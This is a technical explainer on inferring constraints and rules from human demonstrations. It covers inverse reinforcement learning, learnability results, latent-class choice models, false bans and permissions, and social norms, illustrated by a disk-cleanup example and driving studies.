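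But the check fails if the analyst adds a feature for deleting installers and the rule restricts that same action. To separate the rule from the reward this way, the analyst has to assume that people have no special dislike of the forbidden action, and whether they do is often what we want to find out.

More demonstrations help a learner imitate the expert under the same conditions, but they don't remove the ambiguity about which reward the expert was pursuing. With ten features scaled between −1 and 1, and weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the paper's formula implies that about 19,200 sufficiently long demonstrations are enough for a 95% chance of learning behaviour that scores within 0.1 of the expert's.

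Another approach is to stop trying to separate the two and learn a penalty that all tasks share. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) proved in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* that such a penalty may not exist, even when the rewards are known. Suppose the 75% limit on using the quick way applies to each of two kinds of job, and the quick way saves 2 minutes in one kind and 5 in the other. People who always choose the best permitted behaviour will use the quick way in exactly 75% of jobs of each kind. A penalty explains this mixture only if it makes the two ways equally good, so it would have to be 2 minutes in one kind of job and 5 in the other.

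Even for a single kind of job, a penalty of 2 minutes makes using the quick way every time as good as using it 75% of the time, so an agent could break the limit without losing any reward. Lindner and colleagues proved that in some tasks this happens with every reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return.

These results apply to limits on averages. For an outright ban, a large enough penalty reproduces people's behaviour if a permitted route exists, but fails if none does. Liu and colleagues note a similar trade-off in practice, where learning a reward instead of a constraint makes training more stable but the result harder to apply to new settings.

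### When failure becomes unavoidable

Before a car hits a tree, it reaches a point where it can no longer stop or steer away in time. Engineers call the states in which the car has already crashed the *failure set*. The larger set of states from which it can no longer avoid crashing is the *backward reachable tube*. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that an idealised form of constraint inference finds the tube, although researchers usually assume it finds the failure set.

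The proof starts from the fact that a driver who never crashes never enters the tube. A rule against hitting trees and a rule against entering the tube therefore allow the same successful trips, and the same trips are best under both, so no safe demonstration can distinguish the two rules.

In the idealised method, the learner first acts as if nothing were forbidden. A classifier then compares the states that the learner and the expert visit, and scores each state by

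log(how often the learner visits / how often the expert visits)

The score is infinite in states that the learner visits and the expert never does. These states match the tube exactly only if the reward is known, the optimisation is perfect, and the classifier can represent any function. The learner and the expert must also behave randomly enough to visit every state open to them. Demonstrations of several tasks relax this last requirement, because they only have to cover the safe states collectively.

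Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle despite disturbances such as wind. They used about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. When the car had strong control over its speed and steering, the inferred region nearly matched the obstacle. When its control was about half as strong, the region was larger and resembled the tube they had calculated separately.

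The same thing can happen in the disk job. Suppose a rule forbids compressing old logs but allows deleting installers. Deleting the installers leads to node 3, where there is no permitted way to finish, so someone who plans ahead never deletes them. The records are the same as if the rule had forbidden deleting installers. An agent that could finish from node 3 another way, such as by emptying the recycling bin, could safely delete the installers, but the learned constraint would stop it.

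A constraint learned from a clumsy car is likewise too cautious for an agile one. Qadri and colleagues argue that a constraint learned from a very agile car can be used for a clumsier one, because it contains only the real failures and the clumsier car can plan around them. This works only if the clumsier car plans its whole path with an accurate model of its own abilities. If it checks only its current position, it may enter a state from which it can't recover. They suggest finding the failure set itself by learning from demonstrators with different abilities and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids.

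Demonstrations rarely cover all the safe states. Yang and Sibai (2025) warn in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* that if an expert departs from the assumed behaviour for reasons other than safety, the method will mark as forbidden the safe states the expert skips. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) saw a similar error in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*. From 20 demonstrations on a 6-by-6 grid, their algorithm correctly identified the water tiles as forbidden but also banned several harmless tiles that nobody had visited. More varied demonstrations could correct this error, but they can't separate a failure from its tube (the states from which that failure is unavoidable) if all the demonstrators have the same abilities.

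### Learning from permitted examples only

Gold studied a simpler form of this problem in *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), long before work on constraint inference. In his setup, a learner sees only grammatical sentences, one at a time, and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and stays correct, whatever order the sentences come in, provided every sentence of the language appears at some point.

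Gold proved that no learner can learn every language in a class that contains all finite languages and at least one infinite one. Once the learner guesses the infinite language, the true language may contain only the sentences seen so far, and no later sentence will show that the guess is wrong. A learner that never makes that guess fails if the infinite language is the true one.

We can treat permitted routes as the sentences in Gold's result. The four-route network has only 15 possible non-empty sets of permitted routes, all finite, so a learner can succeed by always guessing that only the routes seen so far are allowed. Gold's result matters when routes can loop or an agent can run command sequences of any length. No learner can then succeed in every case if the permitted set might be either everything or any finite list.

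Angluin showed in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data* (1980) which classes of languages can be learned from positive examples alone. Each candidate language needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its examples that no smaller candidate also contains, and the learner needs a procedure for listing that set. Suppose we know that at most one of ten folders is protected. One deletion from each folder is a tell-tale for "none", so this class is learnable. Narrowing the list of possible rules can therefore make a problem solvable when more logs would not.

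These results apply only partly to people's choices. They assume that every example is permitted, so after a single accidental deletion the learner would always treat deleting as allowed. They also ignore how often each example appears, whereas constraint inference relies on frequencies to treat an action's absence as evidence that it is prohibited.

*Identifying Languages from Stochastic Examples* (Angluin, 1988) shows that drawing examples at random doesn't make any more classes of languages learnable if the learner can assume nothing about the probabilities. Far more classes become learnable if the probabilities come from a suitably restricted family that the learner can compute. Constraint inference resembles this second case when the reward is known, because the learner can predict how often people would use each permitted route. If the reward is unrestricted, any route's absence could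 simply mean that people rarely want to use it.

Even in the better case, a learner that will eventually be right may not know when it is right. To decide whether a link is banned or carries a finite penalty, it could guess "ban" until somebody uses the link, then switch to "penalty". This would eventually give the right answer in either case, but if the penalty were 20, the guess would probably stay wrong for billions of trips.

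An agent that has to act safely without knowing every prohibition can limit itself to behaviour that the demonstrations guarantee is safe. Lindner and colleagues describe each behaviour by its average features and prove that any mixture of safe demonstrations is also safe, provided that the rules limit weighted sums of those features. They also prove that no set larger than these mixtures can be guaranteed safe without knowledge of the rewards or the rules. Suppose the features are minutes of work and gigabytes of irreplaceable data lost, and the demonstrations take 3, 4 and 6 minutes and lose nothing. A new method that takes 5 minutes and loses nothing is in the safe set, and deleting the backups is outside it. The agent would also refuse a harmless method that takes 2 minutes, because that is outside the set too.

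## What if the people observed differ in ways the data do not show?

Most constraint inference algorithms assume that everyone in the logs obeys the same rules and wants the same things. Real logs mix people with different tastes, knowledge and permissions, and often don't record these differences. Economists call such unrecorded differences *unobserved heterogeneity*.

Suppose a company forbids 70% of its staff to delete old installers, an action represented by the link from node 2 to node 3 in the four-route network. The other 30% may delete them and don't mind doing so. The company has no other rules about the disk, and everyone cares equally about time.

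| Route | Barred staff (70%) | Free staff (30%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes (delete the backups) | 72.1% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| 3 minutes (caches, programs) | 26.5% | 24.2% | 25.8% |
| 4 minutes (caches, installers, logs) | 0 | 8.9% | 2.7% |
| 6 minutes (move the videos) | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

An analyst who thinks all staff are alike expects people to take the 4-minute route in 8.9% of jobs, but sees it in only 2.7%. To fit the logs, the model needs an extra cost x on the link, where

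exp(−4 − x) / (0.1876 + exp(−4 − x)) = 0.0267

and 0.1876 is the sum of exp(−length) over the other three routes. The solution is x = 1.27 minutes. This mild penalty is true of nobody, because deleting installers has no extra cost for 30% of the staff and is forbidden to the rest.

The pooled model still reproduces the last column of the table exactly, and its predictions are wrong only when conditions change. If deleting installers and compressing logs became instant, the 4-minute route would take 1 minute. The pooled model predicts that 36% of people would then choose it. The true figure would be 20%, and making the route even faster could not raise it above 30%. An agent that had learned the pooled model would delete a barred person's installers whenever this saved more than 1.27 minutes.

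The opposite error is to mistake one group's preference for a rule that applies to everyone. Suppose the company has no rule about installers, but software testers did 95 of the 100 recorded jobs. They reinstall programs every week, so losing an installer bothers them as much as 10 extra minutes of work. People who don't mind losing installers did the other five jobs. There is a 63% chance that nobody deleted an installer in the 100 jobs. If nobody did, an analyst who assumes that everyone cares only about time would find the logs 11,000 times as probable with a ban as without one. An agent that learned the ban would refuse to delete installers for people who would be glad to have them deleted.

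### Letting tastes vary

The standard remedy in econometrics is the *mixed logit*, which averages the logit formula over the tastes in the population:

P(r) = ∫ L(r given β) f(β) dβ

Here L(r given β) is the logit probability that a person with coefficients β takes route r, and f(β) describes how common those coefficients are. If there are only a few types of people, the integral becomes a sum over *latent classes*, which are groups that the data don't label:

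P(r) = Σ s(c) L(r given β(c))

Class c has coefficients β(c) and makes up a share s(c) of the population. If the barred class has a share of 0.7 and the free class has a share of 0.3, the probability that a person takes the 4-minute route is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.089, or 0.027.

The analyst has to choose the form of f, and Train (2008), in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*, explains why every common choice causes problems. A normal distribution extends on both sides of zero. If the penalty for deleting installers has a mean of 2 minutes and a standard deviation of 2, the model implies that 16% of people would rather delete them than keep them. A lognormal distribution keeps every penalty positive, but its long tail gives some people implausibly large ones. Some analysts use a triangular distribution that runs from zero to twice the mean, so a single number sets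 both the average penalty and how much it varies. None of these suits the company with the rule, where people either have no penalty or face a ban. Latent classes suit it better if the analyst picks a sensible number of them.

In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) proved that, under mild conditions, a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as the analyst likes. But they point out that the theorem doesn't show how to choose a simple distribution, and that the data may not single one out. A close match to the probabilities also doesn't show whether people are following a rule. If 70% of the staff disliked deleting installers as much as 20 extra minutes of work, the shares in the table would be the same to many decimal places.

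Ignoring differences in taste can distort all of a model's estimates, including those for features unrelated to the suspected rule. In the simulated route choices in *Choice Models with Stochastic Variables and Random Coefficients*, leaving out the variation in tastes biased every coefficient and worsened the fit. The paper also applies a model that includes this variation to the routes of real trucks. The four-route network shows how such a bias arises. Suppose half the people have a coefficient of −0.5 per minute and the other half −2, so the average is −1.25. Their jobs take 2.52 minutes on average, and a model with one coefficient for everyone matches that time at −0.91, which makes people look less sensitive to time than they are on average.

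Mixed models are slow to estimate on real networks because the computer has to simulate many possible sets of tastes. Zimmermann and Frejinger list estimation times of 72 to 120 hours for a mixed recursive logit on a network of 7,459 links.

### Following the same person

If each person contributes one trip and the routes never change, no amount of data will reveal the two groups of staff. The shares in the table fit a company where 30% are free to delete installers and don't mind it. They fit equally well if half are free and dislike it by 0.55 minutes, or if everyone is free and dislikes it by 1.27 minutes.

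Observing choices as the routes change would help. Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011) proved that the distribution of tastes in a logit model can be identified if the attributes of the options vary, even over a small range. For instance, the explanations above would predict different shares of people taking each route if deleting installers became quicker. A log in which each route's time never changes lacks this variation.

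It also helps to observe the same person repeatedly, because people bring the same tastes and permissions to each job. The probability of one person's whole sequence of choices is

P(sequence) = Σ s(c) K(c), with K(c) = Π L(choice t given β(c))

The product covers all of the person's choices and is inside the sum because the model assumes that nobody changes class. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that this person belongs to class c:

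s(c) K(c) / Σ s(d) K(d)

The table applies these formulas to the company. It compares a model that gives everyone the 1.27-minute penalty with the actual situation, in which 70% are barred.

| Jobs per person | Never delete installers if everyone has the penalty | Never delete installers if 70% are barred | Chance that a person who never does so is barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 97.3% | 72% |
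| 10 | 76.3% | 81.8% | 86% |
| 50 | 25.9% | 70.3% | 99.6% |

After one job, the two models can't be told apart, and avoiding the installers barely raises a person's chance of being barred above the initial 70%. After 50 jobs, the difference is obvious. If nobody breaks the rule, a single deletion proves that a person is free to delete installers. But the last column holds only if the company has just these two groups. If it also employs testers who would spend up to 10 extra minutes to avoid deleting installers, 50 jobs won't distinguish them from barred staff. Repeated observations show which people avoid a step, but not whether they avoid it because of a rule or a strong dislike.

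The calculation also took the size and tastes of each class as known. Train estimates them by *expectation-maximisation*, a method for problems where part of the data is missing, in this case each person's class. It starts with a guess at every class's share and coefficients and calculates the probability that each person belongs to each class. It then fits a separate logit for each class, weighting each person's choices by the probability that the person belongs to that class. The average of these probabilities becomes the class's new share, and the process repeats until the results settle. Earlier latent class models often had only two or three classes. Train used this method to fit 20 classes to nearly 10,000 choices between vehicles in under 30 minutes.

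Estimating a mixed logit model can produce a poor solution if the starting values are bad. The UK Department for Transport's *Mixed Logit Models* (2014) recommends trying a range of starting values and comparing the results with an ordinary logit, and warns that an estimation that converges is not necessarily valid. Even a valid model can't separate some differences between people. Hess and Train (2017) showed that neither mixed logit nor latent class models can distinguish differences in how random people's choices are from other reasons why their tastes for different attributes are correlated. More flexible models don't solve this problem, as Tran and colleagues note that a neural network can use persistent differences between travellers to improve its predictions without identifying their source.

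### Separate tastes with shared bans

*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference*, the algorithm that Shah and colleagues tested on a grid with water tiles, combines latent classes with the search for bans. It assumes that each group has its own reward weights but that everyone obeys the same set of bans, C. A trip that breaks a ban has probability zero, and any other trip has probability

P(trip) = Σ π(k) exp(R(trip given k)) / Z(C, k)

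Here π(k) is the share of group k, R is the trip's reward under group k's weights, and Z is the sum of exp(R) over all trips that C allows.

The algorithm estimates the groups by expectation-maximisation. It calculates how likely each trip is to have come from each group, then updates the groups' shares and adjusts their weights until the predicted features of trips match the observed ones. It then runs the same greedy search for bans as the single-group method, but scores each ban by how much it improves the fit across all groups together.

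In the main demonstration, simulated travellers crossed a 6-by-6 grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. One group liked grass, the other liked rocks, and neither could enter water. Shah and colleagues mixed ten trips from each group and gave them to the algorithm without labels. It correctly learned that one group favoured grass and avoided rocks, and that the other did the reverse. It also identified the water tiles as banned, but wrongly included harmless ones, such as an ordinary tile at the top right. Since each group's preferred terrain lay elsewhere, neither had gone there. The demonstration was also an easy test of finding bans, because both groups had a negative weight for water as well as being unable to enter it. It couldn't show whether the algorithm can tell a shared dislike from a shared prohibition.

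Shah and colleagues compared the inferred bans with the true ones on a 5-by-5 grid. The mean squared error was 0.027 for their algorithm, 0.25 for a later version of Scobee and Sastry's method, and 0.36 for the neural network method of Malik and colleagues. When every cell is either banned or allowed, this error is the share of cells misclassified, so 0.027 is less than one cell in 25.

Separating the groups seems to explain little of that advantage. Shah and colleagues also ran their algorithm with one group instead of two on 50 sets of mixed demonstrations. The error was 0.0267 with one group and 0.0233 with two, while the standard deviation between sets was above 0.03. The algorithm banned 2.2% of harmless cells with one group and 2.1% with two. The advantage more likely arose because the algorithm learned the reward from the trips, whereas the older methods took a reward as given.

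The number of false bans also depends on the threshold that stops the search. Of the four values that Shah and colleagues tried, the highest, 2.0, produced the fewest false bans. But with a single group, a ban meets that threshold only if it removes more than 86% of the predicted trips, so the algorithm would also miss most real bans. The analyst must also choose the number of groups in advance. If there are too few, the algorithm blends different tastes into one distorted reward.

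The algorithm would miss the company's rule against deleting installers, because it considers only bans that no one in the logs has broken, and staff exempt from the rule delete installers regularly. If the analyst has included a feature for deleting installers, the algorithm can represent the barred staff as a group that strongly dislikes deleting them. Otherwise it cannot represent the difference between the two groups.

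### Shared tastes with separate bans

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Modal Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Demonstrations*, assume the opposite, that all demonstrators pursue the same reward but each type has its own constraints. Their example is the distance drivers keep from the vehicle ahead, which should be different for trucks and cars. An agent that applied a car's limit to a truck could cause a serious accident.

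The method first sorts the demonstrations by type. A neural network estimates how often each type would take each action in each state, and the method assigns each trip to the type that makes the whole trip most probable. Qiao and colleagues use whole trips because different types often behave alike at any one moment, as a truck and a car do when waiting at a red light. For each type, the method then learns which actions are permitted and trains an agent to imitate the demonstrators within those limits. It repeats these steps until the agents reproduce the demonstrations. In tests on grids and simulated robots, Qiao and colleagues found that the method recovered constraints better than those they compared it with.

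Sorting works well when a trip contains enough evidence of its type, but a trip through the four-route network contains very little. Even with an exact model of how both groups behave, the method would assign every trip that avoids the installers to the barred group, although free staff made 28% of those trips.

If each record instead covered 50 jobs by one person, both algorithms could find the two groups. Shah and colleagues' algorithm would attribute the difference between the groups to taste, while Qiao and colleagues' method would infer a ban. Each explanation follows from what the algorithm assumes people share, so the analyst needs other evidence to tell whether the groups differ in their preferences or their permissions.

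### Different goals can help

Differences between people are useful when everyone obeys the same rules and differs only in their goals. Lindner and colleagues use this to construct a safe set from mixtures of safe demonstrations, without needing to know the demonstrators' goals.

Suppose the rules limit some weighted sum of the average numbers of installers and programs that people delete per job. One person wants to keep all programs and deletes ten installers. Another wants to keep the installers and deletes four programs. A third is in no hurry and moves the videos, deleting neither. If all three obeyed the rules, every mixture of their behaviour is safe, including an average of five installers and two programs per job, which nobody in the logs did. Eight installers and three programs is outside this set of mixtures. If all three had wanted to keep their programs and deleted ten installers,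 the set would contain only that combination.

Lindner and colleagues proved that the safe set eventually becomes large enough for an agent to do as well as the true rules allow. The result holds only if people pursue varied goals at least roughly optimally and the agent's later goals resemble theirs. This can take many demonstrations, because they have to reach the corners of the true safe set. With ten rules and ten features, the set could have on the order of 100,000 corners.

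They tested the method in a driving simulator with a four-way junction. The demonstrations included only left and right turns, and the agent then had to drive straight on. It stayed within the limits, and also did so when the other cars changed from very defensive to very aggressive driving. Agents trained by inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored limits that conflicted with their reward, such as the speed limit and the distance to other cars. The safe agent needed about 200 demonstrations to perform well. When the optimiser couldn't find a way to drive within the safe set, the car stopped before the junction and stayed there.

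### Permissions that depend on the role

The guarantee fails if the demonstrators have different permissions. Suppose the person who deleted ten installers is an administrator, and trainees may not delete any. The safe set would still include deleting ten installers, so an agent that relied on it to delete installers for a trainee would break the rule.

If the logs record job titles, the analyst can avoid this by inferring a separate set of bans for each role. The administrators' choices then also show what people do when they are free to choose. Of 1,000 jobs at the company, 300 would be done by administrators, who are free to delete installers, and 700 by trainees, who are barred from doing so. We would expect administrators to delete installers in about 27 of their jobs. If trainees were equally free and had the same tastes, they would do so in about 62 of theirs. If trainees never delete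 installers, chance can't explain the difference. They might still avoid the step because they lack the password or can't tell which installers are safe to delete. If a trainee starts deleting installers on the day of a promotion, a difference in taste is an unlikely explanation, but the promotion may have come with the password and some training as well as permission.

Promotions also violate the assumption that people never change class. If an analyst combines a person's jobs from before and after a promotion, one later deletion is enough to classify that person as free even for the months when the rule applied.

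Job titles can also improve a latent class model. Train notes that most such models let the chance of belonging to a class depend on recorded characteristics. An agent could then estimate that a new employee with a certain title is probably free to delete installers. But if that probability is 95%, an agent that deletes installers for every such employee would still break the rule for about one in 20.

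Splitting the logs by role leaves less evidence about each role. If trainees had done only 20 of the recorded jobs, there would be a 16% chance of seeing no deleted installers in those jobs even if trainees were as free to delete them as administrators.

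## When does a learned rule only record what people usually do?

Even if everyone in the logs has the same tastes and permissions, an algorithm can infer the wrong rules from their habits. People seldom free disk space by moving their videos to another drive, because it takes six minutes, so the algorithm may infer that moving them is forbidden. This error is called a *false ban*. If the company forbids deleting backups but many people do it anyway, the algorithm will make the opposite error, a *false permission*, and infer that deleting them is allowed.

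### Rare actions that look forbidden

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, showed why constraints learned from a single task tend to forbid whatever the expert didn't do. They treat constraint inference as a game. Let J(π, f) be the average total of f over the trips of someone who behaves according to π. If r is the known reward, c a candidate constraint and π_E the expert's behaviour, the aim is to

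maximise J(π, r) subject to J(π, c) ≤ J(π_E, c) for every candidate c

The learned behaviour must earn as much reward as possible while being at least as safe as the expert's, whichever candidate is the true constraint. The method is a game between two players. One trains an agent to earn reward under the current constraint, the other then picks the constraint that penalises the agent most relative to the expert, and the two steps repeat. Kim and colleagues proved that if the true constraint is among the candidates, one of the constraints found this way leads to behaviour that earns at least as much reward as the expert's and, after enough rounds, is almost as safe.

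If the agent acts with some randomness, the best-scoring constraint forbids everything the expert never did, as in Scobee and Sastry's method. Suppose we have logs of 30 disk jobs by people who obey a rule against deleting backups. There is a 34% chance that none of them moved their videos. If nobody did, the best-scoring constraint bans both actions, because banning backup deletion raises an unrestricted agent's penalty by 0.657 per job and banning moving videos raises it by another 0.012. A stopping threshold would remove the ban on moving videos, but it would also remove any real rule that affects as few jobs.

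The remedy that Kim and colleagues propose is to use several tasks with different rewards and the same constraint. For tasks numbered k, the second player chooses the constraint that maximises

Σ [J(π_k, c) − J(π_E,k, c)]

and considers only constraints under which the expert in every task is safe. If the constraint is a list of bans, a single use of an action in any task is enough to clear it. For example, the logs might also cover people handing footage to an editor, who move videos all the time. The ban on moving videos then disappears, while the ban on deleting backups survives because nobody deletes them in either task. But the extra task has to be one in which people want the action. No amount of video editing will show whether people may reinstall the operating system.

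Kim and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but the hidden constraint forbade it. Each of the ten tasks had a start on the left and a goal on the right. A constraint learned from one task contained false walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then combining them also failed, whether by averaging them or by taking the strictest value at each point. A single constraint trained on all ten tasks together roughly matched the real walls. The likely reason is that in joint training, a route through a gap in one task can correct a false wall learned from another, whereas taking the strictest value keeps every false wall.

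In simpler tests with one task, the method recovered a speed limit of 0.75 and a boundary line almost exactly. The researchers had chosen in advance which quantity each rule depended on, by restricting the learned constraint to a linear function of speed in one case and of position in the other. When they added random noise to the expert's actions, the method no longer recovered the exact constraint, though the resulting agent was as safe as the expert and earned more reward.

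To determine the constraint everywhere, Kim and colleagues need as many distinct experts as there are combinations of state and action. The constraint must limit what each expert does, and no expert can be equivalent to a mixture of the others. A 9-by-9 grid with eight possible moves from each cell would need 648 experts. They argue that this goal is too strict, because an agent only needs to know the constraint in the places its tasks take it. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, the number of tasks needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints, though also with the square of the trip length. The guarantee then covers average safety over tasks of the same kind and offers little assurance about an unusual one.

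Kim and colleagues also object that an agent restricted to Lindner and colleagues' safe set can only recombine what experts have already done, so it may do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues deliberately accept these false bans in exchange for a guarantee of safety.

Qadri and colleagues later showed that the method learns which states make failure unavoidable. They had to stop at about 200 tasks because each one requires training a separate agent, and they attributed the remaining errors to parts of the space that the experts had barely covered.

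*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) tested rules that depend on the order of events, such as staying out of blue areas until after reaching a green one. Experts who obey this rule sometimes enter blue areas, so a method that judges each position separately will either permit blue areas too early or forbid them permanently. In new environments, the method of Kim and colleagues and four other methods broke such rules in more than 85.9% of runs, except that one method broke few rules in a surface-wiping task, often because it never left the starting point. Cho and colleagues' own method searches for logical formulas containing words like "until" and "always". It had the lowest violation rates, but still broke the rule in 63.3% of runs of a peg-insertion task, mostly by small margins.

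### Common violations that look permitted

Drivers give a model many examples of rule-breaking. The UK Department for Transport's *Vehicle Speed Compliance Statistics* for 2022 show that in free-flowing traffic, about half of cars exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads, and nearly half did so on motorways. A model trained on these drivers would correctly learn that 33 mph is an ordinary speed on a 30 mph road, but it would get the law wrong.

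Suppose the company in the disk-log example forbids deleting backups, but half the staff ignore the rule, the same degree of disobedience as before, and everyone cares only about time. People then delete the backups in 32.9% of jobs. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm will drop the ban after the first deletion, while a route-choice model will estimate a penalty of 1.4 minutes for deleting the backups. If only 5% of the staff ignored the rule, the estimated penalty would be 4.0 minutes, so an agent would still delete the backups whenever the alternative took more than six minutes.

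*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* measured how such demonstrations affect four learning methods. The researchers trained simulated robots to obey a known limit on their position, then had them take random actions during recording so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the recorded trips broke it. As this share rose, agents trained on the recordings broke the limit significantly more often and earned less reward while obeying it. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but it too became much worse at 80%. Two others, one based on imitation and one that trains a classifier to tell expert trips from generated ones, were especially vulnerable.

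People's violations are probably harder to deal with than those of a robot acting at random, which breaks the limit whether or not it gains anything. A driver speeds to save time, so the violations are just what a model would predict from someone who is free to speed.

The benchmark also shows how much error remains when every demonstration obeys the rule. Its highway test placed a simulated car among traffic recorded on German motorways. The demonstrations came from agents that knew the limits, because nobody knows exactly which limits the real drivers observed. The table gives the share of 100 test drives in which each method's agent broke the rule.

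| Method | Drove faster than 40 metres per second | Came within 20 metres of another car |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-based | 14% | 19% |
| Classifier | 33% | 33% |
| Maximum entropy | 31% | 41% |
| VICRL (a distribution over constraints) | 24% | 31% |

The imitation-based method broke the fewest rules but earned far less reward than the others. All four methods had violation rates this high with clean data, so a trained agent's violations don't prove that the demonstrators broke the rule.

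### A rolling stop that engineers designed

In early 2022, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in the United States because its "Full Self-Driving" test software could roll through stop signs. Tesla had built this behaviour in as a feature, starting in 2020; the software hadn't learned it from drivers. According to the company's recall report to the US road-safety regulator, a car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the feature was switched on, every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less, visibility was good enough, and the car had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. Otherwise, it was supposed to stop. Neural networks helped the car recognise signs and other road users, but people had decided when it could roll. Tesla removed the feature with a software update.

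The case shows that a regulator may reject a habit common among drivers, even when engineers have added precautions. It is not evidence that learning from demonstrations produces illegal driving.

Tesla later developed a system that learns to drive from recordings of people. In his biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Walter Isaacson reports that staff graded clips from customers' cars and trained the system only on good driving, which Musk defined as what a five-star Uber driver would do. Isaacson also reports that about 95% of drivers creep through stop signs. If that is roughly right, a system trained on ungraded clips would learn to do the same, even though nobody designed it to.

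### What people do and what they approve of

Social psychologists distinguish the two things confused in these cases. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990) call what most people do a *descriptive norm* and what most people approve or disapprove of an *injunctive norm*. Descriptive norms influence behaviour by suggesting what is likely to work, while injunctive norms influence it through the prospect of praise or blame.

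In an experiment by Cialdini and colleagues, people returning to their cars in a parking garage found a handbill on the windscreen. The researchers had either cleaned the garage or covered its floor with litter. On the way to the car, each person passed a stranger working for the researchers, who either dropped a handbill or walked by. Seeing the stranger drop one raised the share of people who littered from 32% to 54% in the littered garage, but lowered it from 14% to 6% in the clean one. Cialdini and colleagues explain that the stranger drew attention to what people usually did in that place. The general disapproval of littering was presumably the same in both garages, yet someone inferring rules from behaviour would infer quite different rules for each.

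The norms can also differ within the same person. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Traffic Safety Culture Index* (2018), about 85% of American drivers considered running a red light very dangerous, but nearly a third admitted doing so in the past month when they could have stopped safely. Route logs would include the red lights these drivers ran but not their opinion of running them.

Legal rules are distinct from norms, because people may approve of breaking a law, for example by crossing a solid line to get around a broken-down lorry. A side constraint for an agent will usually come from an injunctive norm (what people approve of) or a formal rule. Constraint inference uses behaviour, which is direct evidence only of the descriptive norm (what people usually do). It infers injunctive norms and formal rules by assuming that people do what is allowed and never do what isn't.

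### Why accurate predictions don't expose the errors

Researchers usually check a learned model by hiding some of the trips during training and seeing how well the model predicts them. This can detect a model that has memorised its training trips, but it is poor at detecting false bans and false permissions because the hidden trips come from the same people with the same habits.

Suppose the analyst trains on 30 jobs in which nobody moved their videos and holds back another ten for testing. There is a 70% chance that nobody moved them in those ten either. In that case the false ban improves the test score, because a model with the ban assigns no probability to a route that nobody took.

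The test is even less helpful with a false permission. If half the staff ignore the rule about backups, a model that adds a 1.4-minute penalty for deleting them will correctly predict the share of held-out jobs in which they are deleted. A model with the company's actual rule assigns zero probability to about a third of the held-out jobs. An analyst who chooses by predictive accuracy will therefore reject the model with the correct rule.

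Tran and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on held-out trips as a measure of prediction only for the population, network and actions in the data. They use tests in a different setting to judge whether a model transfers. To check whether it has recovered the true constraints, they say, researchers need an actual intervention, such as a closure, or simulated data with known constraints. Transport researchers have rarely tested real interventions or transfer between networks.

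### Fewer bans, average limits and graded demonstrations

Most methods already limit the number or total size of the bans, which reduces false bans. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a grid where several sets of forbidden cells explain the same detour, but only the cells across the direct path are needed. Like a stopping threshold, such a limit also removes real rules about things people rarely do. It does not reduce false permissions, which come from having too few bans.

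*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* addresses violations by requiring people to obey a constraint only on average. In its example, a hard constraint says that no trip may use more than 3 units of energy. The soft version says that the average trip may not, so some trips can use 5 if others use less. Formally, the average total of c must satisfy

J(π, c) ≤ β

where β is a budget that the analyst fixes in advance. The algorithm alternates between finding the most rewarding behaviour within the budget and raising the constraint's values on that behaviour, while keeping the expert's average at or below β. A few violations in the demonstrations then no longer rule out a constraint.

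On four synthetic tasks, the mean squared error between the learned and true constraints was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Malik and colleagues' method. On recorded motorway driving, the older method also marked more of the speeds and distances that drivers actually used as unacceptable. The convergence proof covers only an idealised version of the algorithm. If the experts aren't pursuing the reward efficiently, the researchers expect the method to learn a different constraint that makes the experts' behaviour look optimal.

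A budget suits limits on quantities like energy, where using less on one trip can make up for using more on another, but it suits backups badly, because leaving them alone in one job doesn't restore those deleted in another. If 5% of the staff ignore the rule, people delete the backups in 3.3% of jobs, and the budget β has to be at least that high to fit the logs. An agent that keeps within the budget could then delete the backups in 33 of 1,000 jobs.

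Grading the demonstrations is a more promising way to address false permissions. Without grades, a job in which someone deleted the backups is evidence that deletion is allowed. If a manager marks the job as bad, it becomes evidence of a rule against deletion. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) infers constraints from groups of demonstrations that people have ranked, and allows for different degrees of violation. But a grader has to notice the violation, and a low grade might be for something else, such as slowness. Grades also add information about what people approve of, which the routes alone don't contain.

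### Testing what happens after a closure

Changing the circumstances can expose a false ban quickly. Suppose a model has learned the real rule against deleting backups and a false one against moving videos. If the caches are empty and there are no unused programs or old installers, both routes through node 2 are closed, and the model predicts that nobody can finish the job. But people who obey the company's rule will move their videos, and the first person to do so disproves the ban.

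New destinations work in a similar way if they make the neglected action useful. A driver who has never used a certain bridge may cross it on the first trip to the other side of the river. A new destination on the near side would reveal nothing about the bridge.

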